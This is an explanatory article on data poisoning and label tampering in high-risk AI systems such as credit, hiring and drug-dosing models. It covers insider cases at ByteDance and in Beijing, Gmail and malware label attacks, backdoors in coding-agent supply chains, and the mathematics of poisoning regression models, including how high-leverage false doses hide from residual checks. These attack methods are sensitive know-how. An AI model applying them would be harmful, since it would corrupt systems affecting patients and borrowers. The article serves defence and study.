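# Protecting high-risk AI systems against data poisoning and tampering with the target variable

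## What are data poisoning, target-variable data and high-risk AI systems?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or addition of training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. The model learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, so anyone who can change the examples can change the rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Researchers have since poisoned models that work on images, text, and tables of medical and financial data. Much of the danger comes from changes to one column of the data, the target variable, which is the value the model has to predict, such as a drug dose or whether a borrower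 repaid.

### How a bank's model learns from labels

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. It makes one record for each past loan. Each record holds features, which are the facts the bank had when it decided (income, existing debts, the sum requested), and a label, which is the value of the target variable for that loan (1 if the borrower defaulted, 0 if the borrower repaid). Learning from labelled records is called supervised learning. When the target is yes-or-no, as it is here, the task is classification. If the bank wanted to predict how many euros it would lose, the target would be a continuous number and the task would be regression.

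The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. For each applicant it outputs a probability of default, p. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the average error over all n records is as small as it can make it:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(pᵢ, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label of record i. A common loss is −ln(p) for a loan that defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for a loan that the borrower repaid. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 5% chance of default. If the label is 0, the loss is about 0.05. Change the label to 1 and the loss on the same record is about 3.0, nearly sixty times as much, and training now pushes the model towards a higher estimate for people like this one. The formula has no term for whether yᵢ is true.

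Before using the model, the bank tests it on loans that were not used to fit it. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, distinguishes between training data, which fit the parameters, validation data, which help the developer tune the learning process, and testing data, which provide an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. But if someone altered labels in the loan database before the bank divided it up, the test set contains the same false labels in roughly the same proportion, and a model that has learned them will score well. For a reliable test, the bank needs a reference set, a small group of examples with verified labels that it keeps apart from the training data.

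### Poisoning and its neighbours

An attacker can also target an AI system without changing its training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input at the time of use. For example, an applicant moves borrowed money through an account so that a model trained on unaltered data sees a higher income. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, as when an engineer edits the parameters of the finished credit model or a supplier ships a ready-made component with a hidden fault. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish these attacks by what the attacker controls, and use the term data poisoning only when the attacker controls part of the training data. The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC also applies the term to data that a system consults while in operation. The narrower sense is more useful for labels, because labels are used during training.

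The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes labels and leaves the rest of each record unchanged. Attackers can use this method for quite different purposes.

In an indiscriminate attack the attacker wants worse predictions in general. An angry employee might swap "repaid" and "defaulted" at random across the loan book, after which the bank lends to bad risks and turns away good ones. Vassilev and colleagues, who call this availability poisoning, note that flipping labels for this purpose may take a large share of the records, and that the damage usually shows up in standard measures of accuracy. (It shows up, that is, if somebody measures against labels that are still correct.)

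A targeted attack changes predictions for chosen people, cases or classes without changing the others. For example, someone might mark defaulted loans to self-employed borrowers in one town as repaid, so that the bank will approve the next self-employed applicant from that town. Marking a group's repaid loans as defaults would instead shut that group out of credit. Overall accuracy hardly changes in either case because the group is a small part of the bank's business.

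A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. Suppose an employee finds or creates loan records in which the sum requested ends in 37, and labels them all as repaid. The model may learn that such sums are safe. An accomplice then asks for €20,037. The attacker must manipulate both the training data and the application, and the model behaves normally on other applications. The first published backdoor, in 2017, worked the same way on images. Its inventors added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen.

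Research on targeted attacks has concentrated on the clean-label setting, in which attackers cannot change the labels. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the problem is almost too easy for an attacker who controls the labels, since inserting several examples with the desired label is enough. The clean-label setting suits some real cases, such as malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools label it. For a bank or a hospital, attackers who control the labels may be more worrying, because a fair number of its own staff can edit them. Such staff are insiders, people with legitimate access to the data or the training process. An outsider has to break in or feed bad data through an open source or a supplier.

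### Why labels are a weak point

People make many labels by hand, and software makes many of the others. For example, a radiologist types "no abnormality", a recruiter clicks "reject", or an older model sorts messages into fraud and not fraud. Anyone who can influence that person or software can influence the label without needing access to the training process.

Changing a record's label also reverses the record's effect on the model. If 200 past borrowers have identical features and 10 of them defaulted, the model minimises its loss for the group by predicting a 5% chance of default. Deleting one of the repaid loans raises the best prediction only to 10 in 199, or 5.03%. Flipping that loan's label instead raises it to 11 in 200, or 5.5%, because the model loses an example of repayment and gains an example of default. If an attacker flips all 10 defaults to "repaid", the best prediction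 for the group falls to zero. In a data set of 100,000 loans, those ten changes amount to a poisoning rate (the share of training records that the attacker has altered or added) of 0.01%. A real model's prediction would change less than this, because the model also learns from similar borrowers.

Flipped labels are also hard to detect. Many data-cleaning methods rely on poisoned records looking different from ordinary ones, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. A record with a flipped label still describes a real borrower with a real income, so a check that looks only at the features will find nothing odd. Any trace of the attack lies in how well the label fits the features, and that fit is imperfect even in clean data, since some well-paid people default.

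Labels also tend to be recorded later than the rest of the data. A bank can complete a loan record on the day of the loan except for the outcome, which it adds months later and sometimes corrects. Because staff and software have good reason to change labels, a malicious change does not stand out.

### Honest error and tampering

Many labels are wrong even though nobody has attacked the data. A clerk books a repayment to the wrong account and a good borrower appears as a defaulter, or two radiologists disagree about a shadow on a scan. Tampering differs from honest error in intent, which a database does not record.

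The pattern of errors in the data is a fallible clue to whether someone introduced them deliberately. Careless mistakes tend to be scattered and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker picks the records that best serve the purpose. But honest errors can be systematic too. A branch that misunderstands the definition of default will mislabel its whole loan book in one direction, which looks statistically much like a targeted attack. Some cases fall in between. A loan officer who reports bad loans as healthy to protect a bonus has falsified labels on purpose, perhaps without knowing that a model will learn from them. This makes the model just as wrong, but it is not data poisoning in the strict sense, which requires an intention to change the model.

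EU law makes a similar division. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, show that the Act covers unintended errors and faults under "robustness" and deliberate manipulation under "cybersecurity". They call the split artificial, because the EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both kinds of cause. The criticism seems fair for labels, since a bank that finds 300 wrong ones will often not know at first whether they were changed by accident or on purpose. The AI Act also refers to attackers as "unauthorised third parties", which describes a hacker better than an employee with authorised access.

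### Where the target variable comes from, and when the truth arrives

The model's developer chooses the target variable, usually as a compromise between what the organisation wants to know and what it has on record. The table gives typical arrangements.

| Application | Usual target variable | Source of the label | When the true outcome becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | Whether the scan shows disease | A radiologist's reading, sometimes a biopsy | Days or weeks with a biopsy; months or years for a missed tumour |
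| Drug dosing | The dose that kept a patient in the safe range | Prescriptions and laboratory results | Days to weeks, depending on the drug |
| Consumer credit | Default within a set period, often 90 days of arrears in the first year or two | The bank's payment ledger | A year or more; never for refused applicants |
| Hiring | A recruiter's past choice, or a later performance rating | Recruiters and managers | Months to years for performance; never for rejected applicants |
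| Card fraud | Whether a payment was fraudulent | An analyst's verdict or a cardholder's complaint | Hours or days for a verdict; weeks or months for a complaint; never if nobody notices |

Most of the quick labels in the table are opinions, while most of the slow ones record events. An opinion is easy to fake because there is often nothing to compare it with at the time. An event such as a missed payment leaves traces elsewhere, such as in bank statements, but the organisation has to wait for it to happen. This wait sets a minimum for one kind of detection delay, the time between the start of tampering and the first justified alarm. For example, a bank that relies on actual defaults to reveal a corrupted credit model cannot learn of the problem until borrowers have had time to default.

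The entries marked "never" are worse. If poisoned labels teach the bank's model to refuse a group of good borrowers, those people never get a loan to repay, so the bank never gets the evidence that would expose the error. The same goes for rejected job applicants. Wrongful approvals eventually show up as losses, but an attack that causes wrongful refusals can last as long as the refusals continue.

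### What "high-risk" means

In the ordinary sense, a high-risk AI system is one whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes this a legal category, with security duties that apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system can qualify as high-risk under the Act in two ways.

One way an AI system can count as high-risk is through product safety rules. The original rule, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, covers an AI system that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists toys and medical devices among the kinds of product covered. Software that reads scans or calculates doses would normally be included if it counts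 as a medical device and needs the outside assessment. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III of the Act, which is a list of uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive within eight broad areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and putting a human in the loop does not by itself take a system out of the category. Providers can claim an exemption for systems that perform minor tasks, such as narrow procedural or preparatory work,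 but never for systems that profile people, such as consumer credit scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* page classes software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk.

In the running example, a model that scores people for consumer loans or mortgages is high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page excludes a model that only monitors credit exposure after the loan from this entry in the high-risk list, and the Commission's draft guidelines exclude a model that assesses only companies. Yet a bank could train its lending and monitoring models on the same table of defaults, and altering one column would then corrupt both.

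Whether a fraud detection system is high-risk depends on its use. The entry on creditworthiness has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, but DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that the European Commission applies it only to systems whose main purpose is catching fraud. A system that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit is high-risk in the Commission's examples, because a flag can delay or block the payment. A false fraud label can also lead a bank to freeze a customer's card, so an organisation that protects its labels only where the Act requires it will leave some labels unprotected even though falsifying them could harm people.

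## Who can alter training data or labels, and has it happened?

Most of the people who could falsify a label handle the data as part of their job. At the bank in the running example, several people handle the record of a default. A loan officer enters the application. The payment ledger records each instalment, and a collections clerk can correct it when a borrower proves that a payment went astray. A data engineer writes a query that turns the ledger into a column of ones and zeros, joins it to the application data, and perhaps adds credit histories from an outside supplier. A data scientist trains the model on the result. Once the model is in use, the bank trains the next version on the loans this one approved and their outcomes.

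The point at which someone changes a label determines what evidence remains. If an engineer edits the training table, the ledger still holds the true outcome, and a comparison of the two would expose the edit. If a clerk edits the ledger, every later copy agrees with it, and the only contrary evidence may be in the borrower's own bank statements. An engineer can also leave the records alone and change the query. Suppose the bank counts a loan as a default after 90 days of arrears. Changing 90 to 120 relabels every borrower who caught up between those two dates, and it looks like a business decision. (It might even be one.)

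### Access, knowledge and motive

*Security for Machine Learning*, a chapter in an O'Reilly book on high-risk applications, lists insiders who manipulate training data among the main threats, along with outside attackers and malicious material hidden in third-party data, models or software. The table splits these groups further. Its last column is a rough judgement for an organisation with ordinary record-keeping and no special checks on labels.

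| Actor | What they can change | What they know about the model | Likely motives | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | The labels in their own batches | Little beyond the labelling instructions | A grievance, a bribe | Fair if several people label each item, otherwise low |
| Staff who record outcomes, such as loan officers and clinicians | Records of their own cases | Little, though they see its decisions daily | Bonuses, favours, hiding a mistake | Low, because correcting records is part of the job |
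| Data engineers and data scientists | Whole tables, labelling rules, often the test set too | A great deal | Rivalry, a grievance, money | Low for a few records, higher if accuracy drops |
| Contractors and consultants | Whatever the project opened to them, sometimes after it has ended | Varies with the project | Payment by a third party, a grievance | Low, especially once they have left |
| Suppliers of datasets and contributors to open ones | Anything in the data they deliver | Little about any one customer | Crime, espionage, protest | Low, because the buyer rarely has the originals |
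| Users whose feedback becomes labels | Their own reports, or many more with fake accounts | What they learn by trying the system | Getting spam or fraud through, protest | High for a flood of reports, low for a trickle |
| Intruders | Whatever the stolen account can reach | Little at first | Extortion, espionage, fraud | Fair, because the break-in itself may raise an alarm |

Data engineers and data scientists are best placed to tamper with training data because they have wide access to it and know how the model learns. They can also alter the test set to match. An annotator who labels one record in a hundred can poison at most 1% of the records alone, which is too few for most indiscriminate attacks, but a targeted attack may need far fewer.

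### The insider who relabels loans

According to O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, employees, consultants and contractors at many companies can access training data with little oversight. An insider could relabel records so that the model offers people like them bigger loans, deeper discounts or cheaper insurance. A malicious insider could also make the model discriminate against a group and deny its members loans they deserve.

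A credit model does not normally see names, so an insider who wants a better score has to change how the model rates people like them. Suppose a data engineer has been in the job for eight months, rents a flat, carries some credit card debt, and wants a loan that the bank would refuse. The engineer finds past borrowers with a similar profile who defaulted, and marks their loans as repaid. When the bank next retrains the model, its estimate of default risk for that profile falls. The engineer can then submit a truthful application like any other customer, and no colleague has to make an exception.

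But the attack also makes credit easier to get for everyone with a similar profile. Some of them will default, and within a year or two the bank may notice losses in that part of its loan book. An attack that shuts a group out of credit causes no such losses that could reveal it.

The O'Reilly article suggests checking for this by running the model on the organisation's own employees, consultants and contractors and looking for unusually favourable predictions. The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would miss an engineer acting for a relative outside the organisation.

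The article also describes a more direct attack, in which an insider with access to the software that applies the model could add a rule approving any applicant listed as 0 years old with 99 years at their current address. This is tampering with code, and it works immediately, without retraining. The author presents these ideas as brainstorming, disclaims expertise in security, and reports no bank where this has happened. The point about access is convincing, but it is less clear that many insiders would choose such a roundabout way to get a loan.

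### The ByteDance intern

The best-known insider case happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The Chinese press usually calls it a "poisoning". On 5 November 2024, ByteDance told its staff that a former intern, unhappy with how his team allocated resources, had written and altered code that June and July to attack the training of the team's research models. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技 on the Chinese news site ifeng, identifies him as Tian Keyu and says ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

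Tian admits part of this. In an October 2026 podcast, he said another intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs and the team's leader had done nothing about it. He said he had responded by using GPT to write a program that stopped or froze that intern's jobs, about five times in ten days. According to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026), he rejects the word "poisoning".

On the day the podcast came out, former colleagues published a far more serious account, alleging that the tampering began in March 2024 and continued until the end of July. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarises the methods they describe. They say Tian altered the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model's parameters, so that training increased the error instead of reducing it. They also say he tied the shuffling of the data to the current time so that nobody could replay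 a failed run and find the cause. The earliest alleged incident involved LlamaGen, an image-generation project. The colleagues say he added noise to the parameters of the text encoder used in its training, a ready-made model that turns captions into numbers.

Tian's colleagues say they made the discovery partly by luck, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The team had spent May to July looking for the cause of intermittent faults, unable to tell whether it lay in the hardware, data, settings or code. The colleagues say Tian took part in the debugging meetings. By their account, someone investigating another failure on 30 July found altered data-loading code on one machine, whose login history showed only its owner and Tian. The next day the team found what looked like sabotage scripts in Tian's personal directory.

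These claims still come from only one side. The ifeng reporters checked the identities of the named witnesses, which is some evidence that the document is authentic but does not test its technical claims. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) warns that the timeline comes from the accusing side and that Tian had not yet answered it. A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open in October 2026. 杨 reports that, according to ByteDance, the attack affected only internal research, and rumours of 8,000 affected processors and losses above $10 million were greatly exaggerated.

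On either account, this was mainly sabotage of the training process. The noise in the text encoder comes closest to data poisoning, because it would have corrupted the features on which LlamaGen trained. Nobody alleges that Tian falsified labels or wanted the models to behave in a particular way; the alleged effect was to make colleagues' training fail. If the colleagues are right, a skilled team needed more than four months to find tampering that kept breaking its training runs. Altered labels usually let training finish normally, so a team would have less reason to investigate.

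### An engineer who deleted the data

Prosecutors in Beijing have obtained a conviction in what they call the city's first criminal case over the sabotage of AI models. *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (张 and 张, 2026) reports that on 3 September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang opened another department's folder on his company's servers and deleted about 89 terabytes of models and training data, using a command that doesn't ask for confirmation. The department stopped all development and spent nearly 20 days recovering most of the files.

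Wang said he had thought the servers were no longer in use. Prosecutors found chat messages in which he arranged to use the company's computers to train models for an acquaintance, and concluded that he had been clearing space for this private work. He received five years and ten months in prison and had to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that a court rejected his appeal on 26 June 2026.

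Wang destroyed data, and no model learned anything false from it, but the same access failures could allow poisoning. His department had lost its right to use those servers weeks earlier, yet his old login still worked and gave him control over files unrelated to his job. The company noticed within a day because its files were disappearing. If he had spent that afternoon changing a few hundred labels instead, no missing files would have alerted the company.

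### False labels from outside

Outsiders have tried to poison the labels of systems that learn from their users. When people mark messages as "spam" or "not spam", they create labels for the mail provider's filter. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter, and that Google had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google detected these attempts because it monitors user reports, and a coordinated flood stands out. These cases don't show how often a patient spammer with a few hundred accounts goes unnoticed.

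Malware labels have a similar weakness. Anyone can upload a suspicious file to the website VirusTotal and see the verdicts of many antivirus products. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual surge of samples from one ransomware family. Someone had generated many variants of a single file, and several antivirus products assigned them to that family, although most of the variants would not run. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes the case as poisoning. False labels did enter shared data, but it is not known who was responsible or why they did it.

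In 2026 the idea of poisoning training data spread to people with a political aim. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, an article from August, describes an online movement that wants to make future AI models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. That intention fits the definition of an indiscriminate poisoning attack. There is no public evidence that the campaign has made a model worse, so it is best counted as an attempt so far. It poses little threat to a credit model that learns from a bank's own ledger, but more to a hospital or public authority that builds on a general-purpose language model trained on web pages.

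### Poisoned datasets from suppliers

An organisation can also acquire false labels by downloading them. Developers rarely train a large model from scratch. They take a finished one and train it further on examples of the behaviour they want (post-training), and both the model and the examples often come from strangers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, discusses how attackers can use this supply chain to turn coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) against their users. It covers both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly or fully trained model. The possible consequences include an attacker running commands on the user's machine.

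An attacker can poison training data without breaking into any system. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, describes an attack that pairs a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action in the training examples. The paper points out that an attacker could plant such examples by contributing them to an open dataset that developers already trust. This backdoor is like the one for loan requests ending in 37, except that the label is an action for the agent to take.

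Tampering with a downloaded model may be cheap too. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an openly available model in a test that took about an hour, cost less than $100 and left almost no trace. Her test and ServiceNow's research were both demonstrations with no real victims.

The danger extends to ordinary labelled data. A hospital that buys 50,000 labelled scans usually cannot check the labels against the patients' biopsies, so it has to trust whoever wrote them. One bad dataset can reach every customer who buys it, which makes suppliers an efficient target for someone who wants to do widespread damage, but a poor one for someone who only wants a particular bank to approve their loan.

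### Are attacks rare, or rarely noticed?

There is arguably little public evidence of serious attacks. Researchers have studied poisoning for about twenty years, but the known incidents are attacks on spam and malware filters, an online protest, and some insiders disrupting or deleting their colleagues' work. As of 2026, there seems to be no public case of someone deliberately altering labels to change a credit, medical or hiring model.

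Perhaps few people have a good reason to poison training data. A bank employee who wants money can inflate an income on an application or approve a friend's loan, and either would work sooner than poisoning. A poisoner has to wait for the next retraining, can't be sure the model will learn what they intended, and risks a career for a somewhat better chance of approval. The insiders in the Chinese cases also used cruder methods. Wang deleted files, and Tian, by his own account, stopped programs. Spammers do try poisoning, which fits this explanation, because they profit from every message that gets through and lose little when Google catches them.

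Attacks may also happen and stay hidden. The O'Reilly chapter on security warns that standard tests of a model will not reveal insider manipulation. Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that detecting whether someone has poisoned a language model is inherently difficult, since a backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. Victims have little reason to publish what they do find. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, knows of hardly any successful operations to sabotage AI or other computer systems, but suspects survivorship bias, because neither victims nor attackers publicise the most successful ones. Disclosure was slow in ByteDance's case. The company dismissed Tian in August 2024 and informed its staff in November, and his colleagues published their technical account only after he had given his own version in a podcast two years later.

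The absence of publicly known attacks on credit models is strong evidence that few have occurred if detection and reporting are good, but nearly worthless as evidence if they are poor. Suppose that victims notice one attack in ten and publish one in ten of those they notice. Each attack then has a 1% chance of becoming known, and the probability of hearing about none of 50 attacks is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If victims instead notice half of all attacks and publish half of those, that probability falls to 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

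Some indirect evidence suggests that poisoning is uncommon. Embezzlement is also secret and embarrassing, yet cases often reach the courts because accomplices talk, auditors find evidence by chance and employees quarrel. If label tampering were widespread in banks or hospitals, a few cases should have surfaced in the same way. But an auditor who finds a falsified loan record will probably treat it as ordinary fraud, and may never ask whether a model was trained on it.

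The known cases are also a skewed sample because their effects were easy to notice. Training runs crashed at ByteDance, files disappeared in Beijing, and Google received floods of user reports. An insider who relabels 30 loans would cause no such disruption and could go unnoticed. Deliberate label tampering in high-risk systems is probably rare so far, mainly because easier crimes are available, but the lack of public cases is only weak evidence of this. The incentives may change. A dishonest loan officer who can override the model has no need to corrupt it. If a bank removes the override to prevent favouritism, altering the training data becomes one of the few remaining ways to influence who gets a loan.

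## How does altering a numerical target variable distort a model?

An attacker who tampers with numerical targets, such as drug doses, interest rates or loan losses, chooses which records to alter and how far to move each value within the range the system accepts. With yes-or-no labels, the attacker can only choose which ones to flip. A straight line fitted to five points shows how the choice of records and the size of the change interact.

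### One false dose among five

Suppose a hospital fits a line to the records of five past patients. The feature x is a score for body size, from 1 to 5. The target y is the daily dose that suited each patient, in milligrams: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Its slope is

slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the x values, here 3. The line always passes through the point where both x and y take their average values. For the true doses the top of the fraction is (−2 × 2) + (−1 × 4) + (0 × 6) + (1 × 8) + (2 × 10) = 20, and the bottom is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The slope is 2, and the line predicts every dose exactly.

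Now someone changes the last dose from 10 to 0. The last term in the numerator drops from 20 to 0, which makes both the numerator and the slope 0. The model therefore recommends the average dose for everybody, and that average has fallen from 6 mg to 4 mg. The largest patient gets less than half the right dose, and the smallest gets twice the right dose, although nobody changed any small patient's record.

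Changing the middle dose from 6 to 0 distorts the model much less. That patient's x equals the average, so the formula multiplies the dose by zero and the slope stays at 2. The average dose falls by 6/5 = 1.2 mg, and so does every prediction.

| x | True dose and original prediction | Prediction after the last dose becomes 0 | Prediction after the middle dose becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
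| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |

### Leverage

Statisticians use the word leverage for the pull that a record has because of its features, whatever its target. With one feature, the leverage of record i is

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where n is the number of records. This gives 0.6 for the patient at x = 5 and 0.2 for the patient at x = 3. If an attacker moves a target by some amount, the model's prediction for that same record moves by h times the amount. A cut of 10 mg at x = 5 lowers the prediction there by 6 mg, and a cut of 6 mg at x = 3 lowers it by 1.2 mg.

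*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, describes leverage for many features, where the distance from the centre accounts for how the features vary together. *Influence Sketching* (2016) explains that leverage is high for records that lie far from the rest in a direction where the data vary little. For example, tall patients and light patients are both common, but a patient who is both very tall and very light is rare, and a false dose in that patient's record will do more harm than one in most other records.

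High leverage also helps to hide the change. A record's residual is the gap between its target and the model's prediction, and many defences flag records with large residuals. But the line moves towards the false value, leaving only a fraction 1 − h of the original gap. At x = 5 the gap shrinks from 10 mg to 4 mg. If the fifth patient is instead at x = 20, with a true dose of 40 mg, the leverage rises to 0.984, and changing that dose to 0 leaves a gap of only 0.64 mg. The altered record then has the smallest residual of the five, while the correct record at x = 4 has the largest, at 3.52 mg. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes the general effect, in which a record that lies far enough out ends up with a very low residual.

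Leverage depends only on the features, so if those are sound, the hospital can calculate it without relying on the recorded doses. It can then compare the doses of its highest-leverage patients with the original prescriptions.

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

An attacker has to plan for the retraining. The defender will fit the model to whatever data are there, and the attacker wants the data that make the outcome of that fit as bad as possible. Researchers write this as one optimisation inside another:

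choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

The second line is the defender's problem. D_tr is the set of correct training records, D_p is the set the attacker adds, and ∪ means that the defender trains on both together. θ contains the model's parameters, which for a line are its slope and intercept. L is the training loss, usually the mean squared error plus, in some models, a penalty on large weights. θ* is the trained model. The first line is the attacker's problem. D′ is a set of clean data, and W measures how badly the trained model does on it. D′ covers all kinds of cases in an indiscriminate attack and only the cases the attacker cares about in a targeted one. An insider who edits existing records solves the same problem with an altered version of D_tr in place of the combined set.

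If an attacker changes the dose recorded for one of the five patients by Δ, the mean squared change in the five predictions is Δ² × hᵢ / 5, where hᵢ is the leverage of the altered record. If the system accepts doses from 0 to 10 mg, lowering the last dose from 10 to 0 has the largest effect, 100 × 0.6 / 5 = 12. Raising the first dose from 2 to 10 comes second at 7.7, and altering the middle record has the least effect, at 1.4. The attacker therefore wants a record with high leverage and a dose that can be changed a lot within the accepted range.

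The calculation is harder with many false records, because each one changes the effect of the others. The standard method is gradient ascent, applied to one record at a time. The attacker works out how a small change to a false record would alter W after retraining, moves the record in the direction that raises W, retrains the model, and repeats this with the next record until W stops rising. A formula gives the exact direction for linear models, but attackers have to approximate it for neural networks.

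### Warfarin doses under attack

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. It used three public data sets: doses of the blood thinner warfarin for about 5,700 patients, interest rates on loans from Lending Club, and house prices. The researchers drew 1,400 records from each and attacked ordinary least squares and three variants that penalise large weights (ridge regression, LASSO and elastic net). The attacker could add up to one false record for every four correct ones, a poisoning rate of 20%, and could set both the features and the target of each false record.

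The worst attack raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. A comparison on house prices at 20% poisoning isolates the effect of the targets. Two attacks each copied real records, changed the targets, and then adjusted only the features. The error reached 0.054 when the targets were mirrored (a price at 0.7 of the range became 0.3) and 0.172 when they were set to the top or bottom of the range.

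Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so the team also translated the errors into doses. With LASSO at 20% poisoning, the dose changed by at least 93.49% for three patients in four, at least 139% for half, and at least 359% for one in ten. The team describes the 93.49% as an average change for 75% of patients, but their results table shows that it is a quartile. The median dose was 30 mg a week, and an increase of 139% would raise that to about 72 mg. At 8% poisoning, half of the patients still had a change of about 75% or more.

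A pharmacist would query many of those doses. The study shows how far an attacker can push the formula when nobody checks its output, so its results are best read as an upper range for a hospital with dose limits and alert staff. However, the attacker did not need the hospital's own data. False records that the researchers designed on a substitute data set usually did about as much damage as records designed on the real one, although for ridge regression on house prices they did less than half as much.

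### Moving only the targets

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) studied a weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the model and has only a smaller sample of similar data. The attack, called Flip, selects the records in that sample whose targets can be changed the most within the permitted range. It keeps their features and sets each target to the end of the range farthest from its original value. For example, it changes a very high dose in a patient's record to the lowest dose the system allows.

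The attack was tested on the same warfarin data, which 59 contributors had pooled. The average contributor had supplied 1.7% of the records, so one malicious contributor could poison roughly 2% of the data. Across seven kinds of model, the median error rose from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week. The number of patients whose predicted dose fell within 20% of the right one dropped by 21%. These shifts are smaller than in the 2018 study but perhaps more worrying, since a pharmacist has no obvious reason to object to a dose that is wrong by a few milligrams.

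Müller and colleagues then repeated the attack on 26 data sets. At 4% poisoning, the mean squared error of most models roughly doubled. Flip also increased the error of neural networks, which an earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues had barely affected. That attack placed false records at the extreme corners of the feature range, and at 10% poisoning it raised a neural network's error only from 0.051 to 0.055. Few real patients have features in the corners, so a flexible model can fit the false records there and still fit everyone else. Flip assigns its false targets to ordinary patients, so the model's predictions for them fall between the false doses and the true ones.

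Flip hardly affected one model, Huber regression, which limits the pull of records with large residuals. Its error on the warfarin data rose from 8.40 to 8.46. But when Jagielski and colleagues used Huber regression as a defence on house prices, the error was 3.28 times as high as with no defence. Leverage probably explains the difference. Their attacker could also choose the features, and a record with extreme features can pull the fitted line so close to itself that it no longer has a large residual, so Huber regression doesn't limit its pull.

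In both studies the attacker adds false records and leaves the correct ones in the data. An insider who edits existing records can distort the model more. In the hospital example, adding a sixth patient with x = 5 and a dose of 0 lowers the prediction at x = 5 from 10 mg to 6.25 mg, because the true record still offsets part of the false one's effect. Editing the true record lowered the prediction to 4 mg. The published figures may therefore be too low for an insider who edits as many records as the attackers in the studies added.

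### TRIM and the problem of where to start

The best-known defence for regression, TRIM, also comes from Jagielski and colleagues. It looks for a group of records that are consistent with one another.

1. The defender decides how many of the records to trust, for example 80%.
2. TRIM picks that many records at random and fits a model to them.
3. It calculates the residual of every record, including those it left out, and keeps the trusted number with the smallest residuals.
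4. It fits the model again to the records it kept.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling.

Against the researchers' own strongest attacks, TRIM kept the error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's and took about 0.02 seconds. The researchers also proved that if there is one false record for every five correct ones, the best possible trimmed fit by ordinary least squares has a mean squared error at most 1.25 times that of the unpoisoned model. But this bound holds only for some group containing at least 80% of the correct records, and the other 20% could all be patients of one kind. TRIM may also miss the best possible fit, because it stops at the first solution it can't improve by swapping records.

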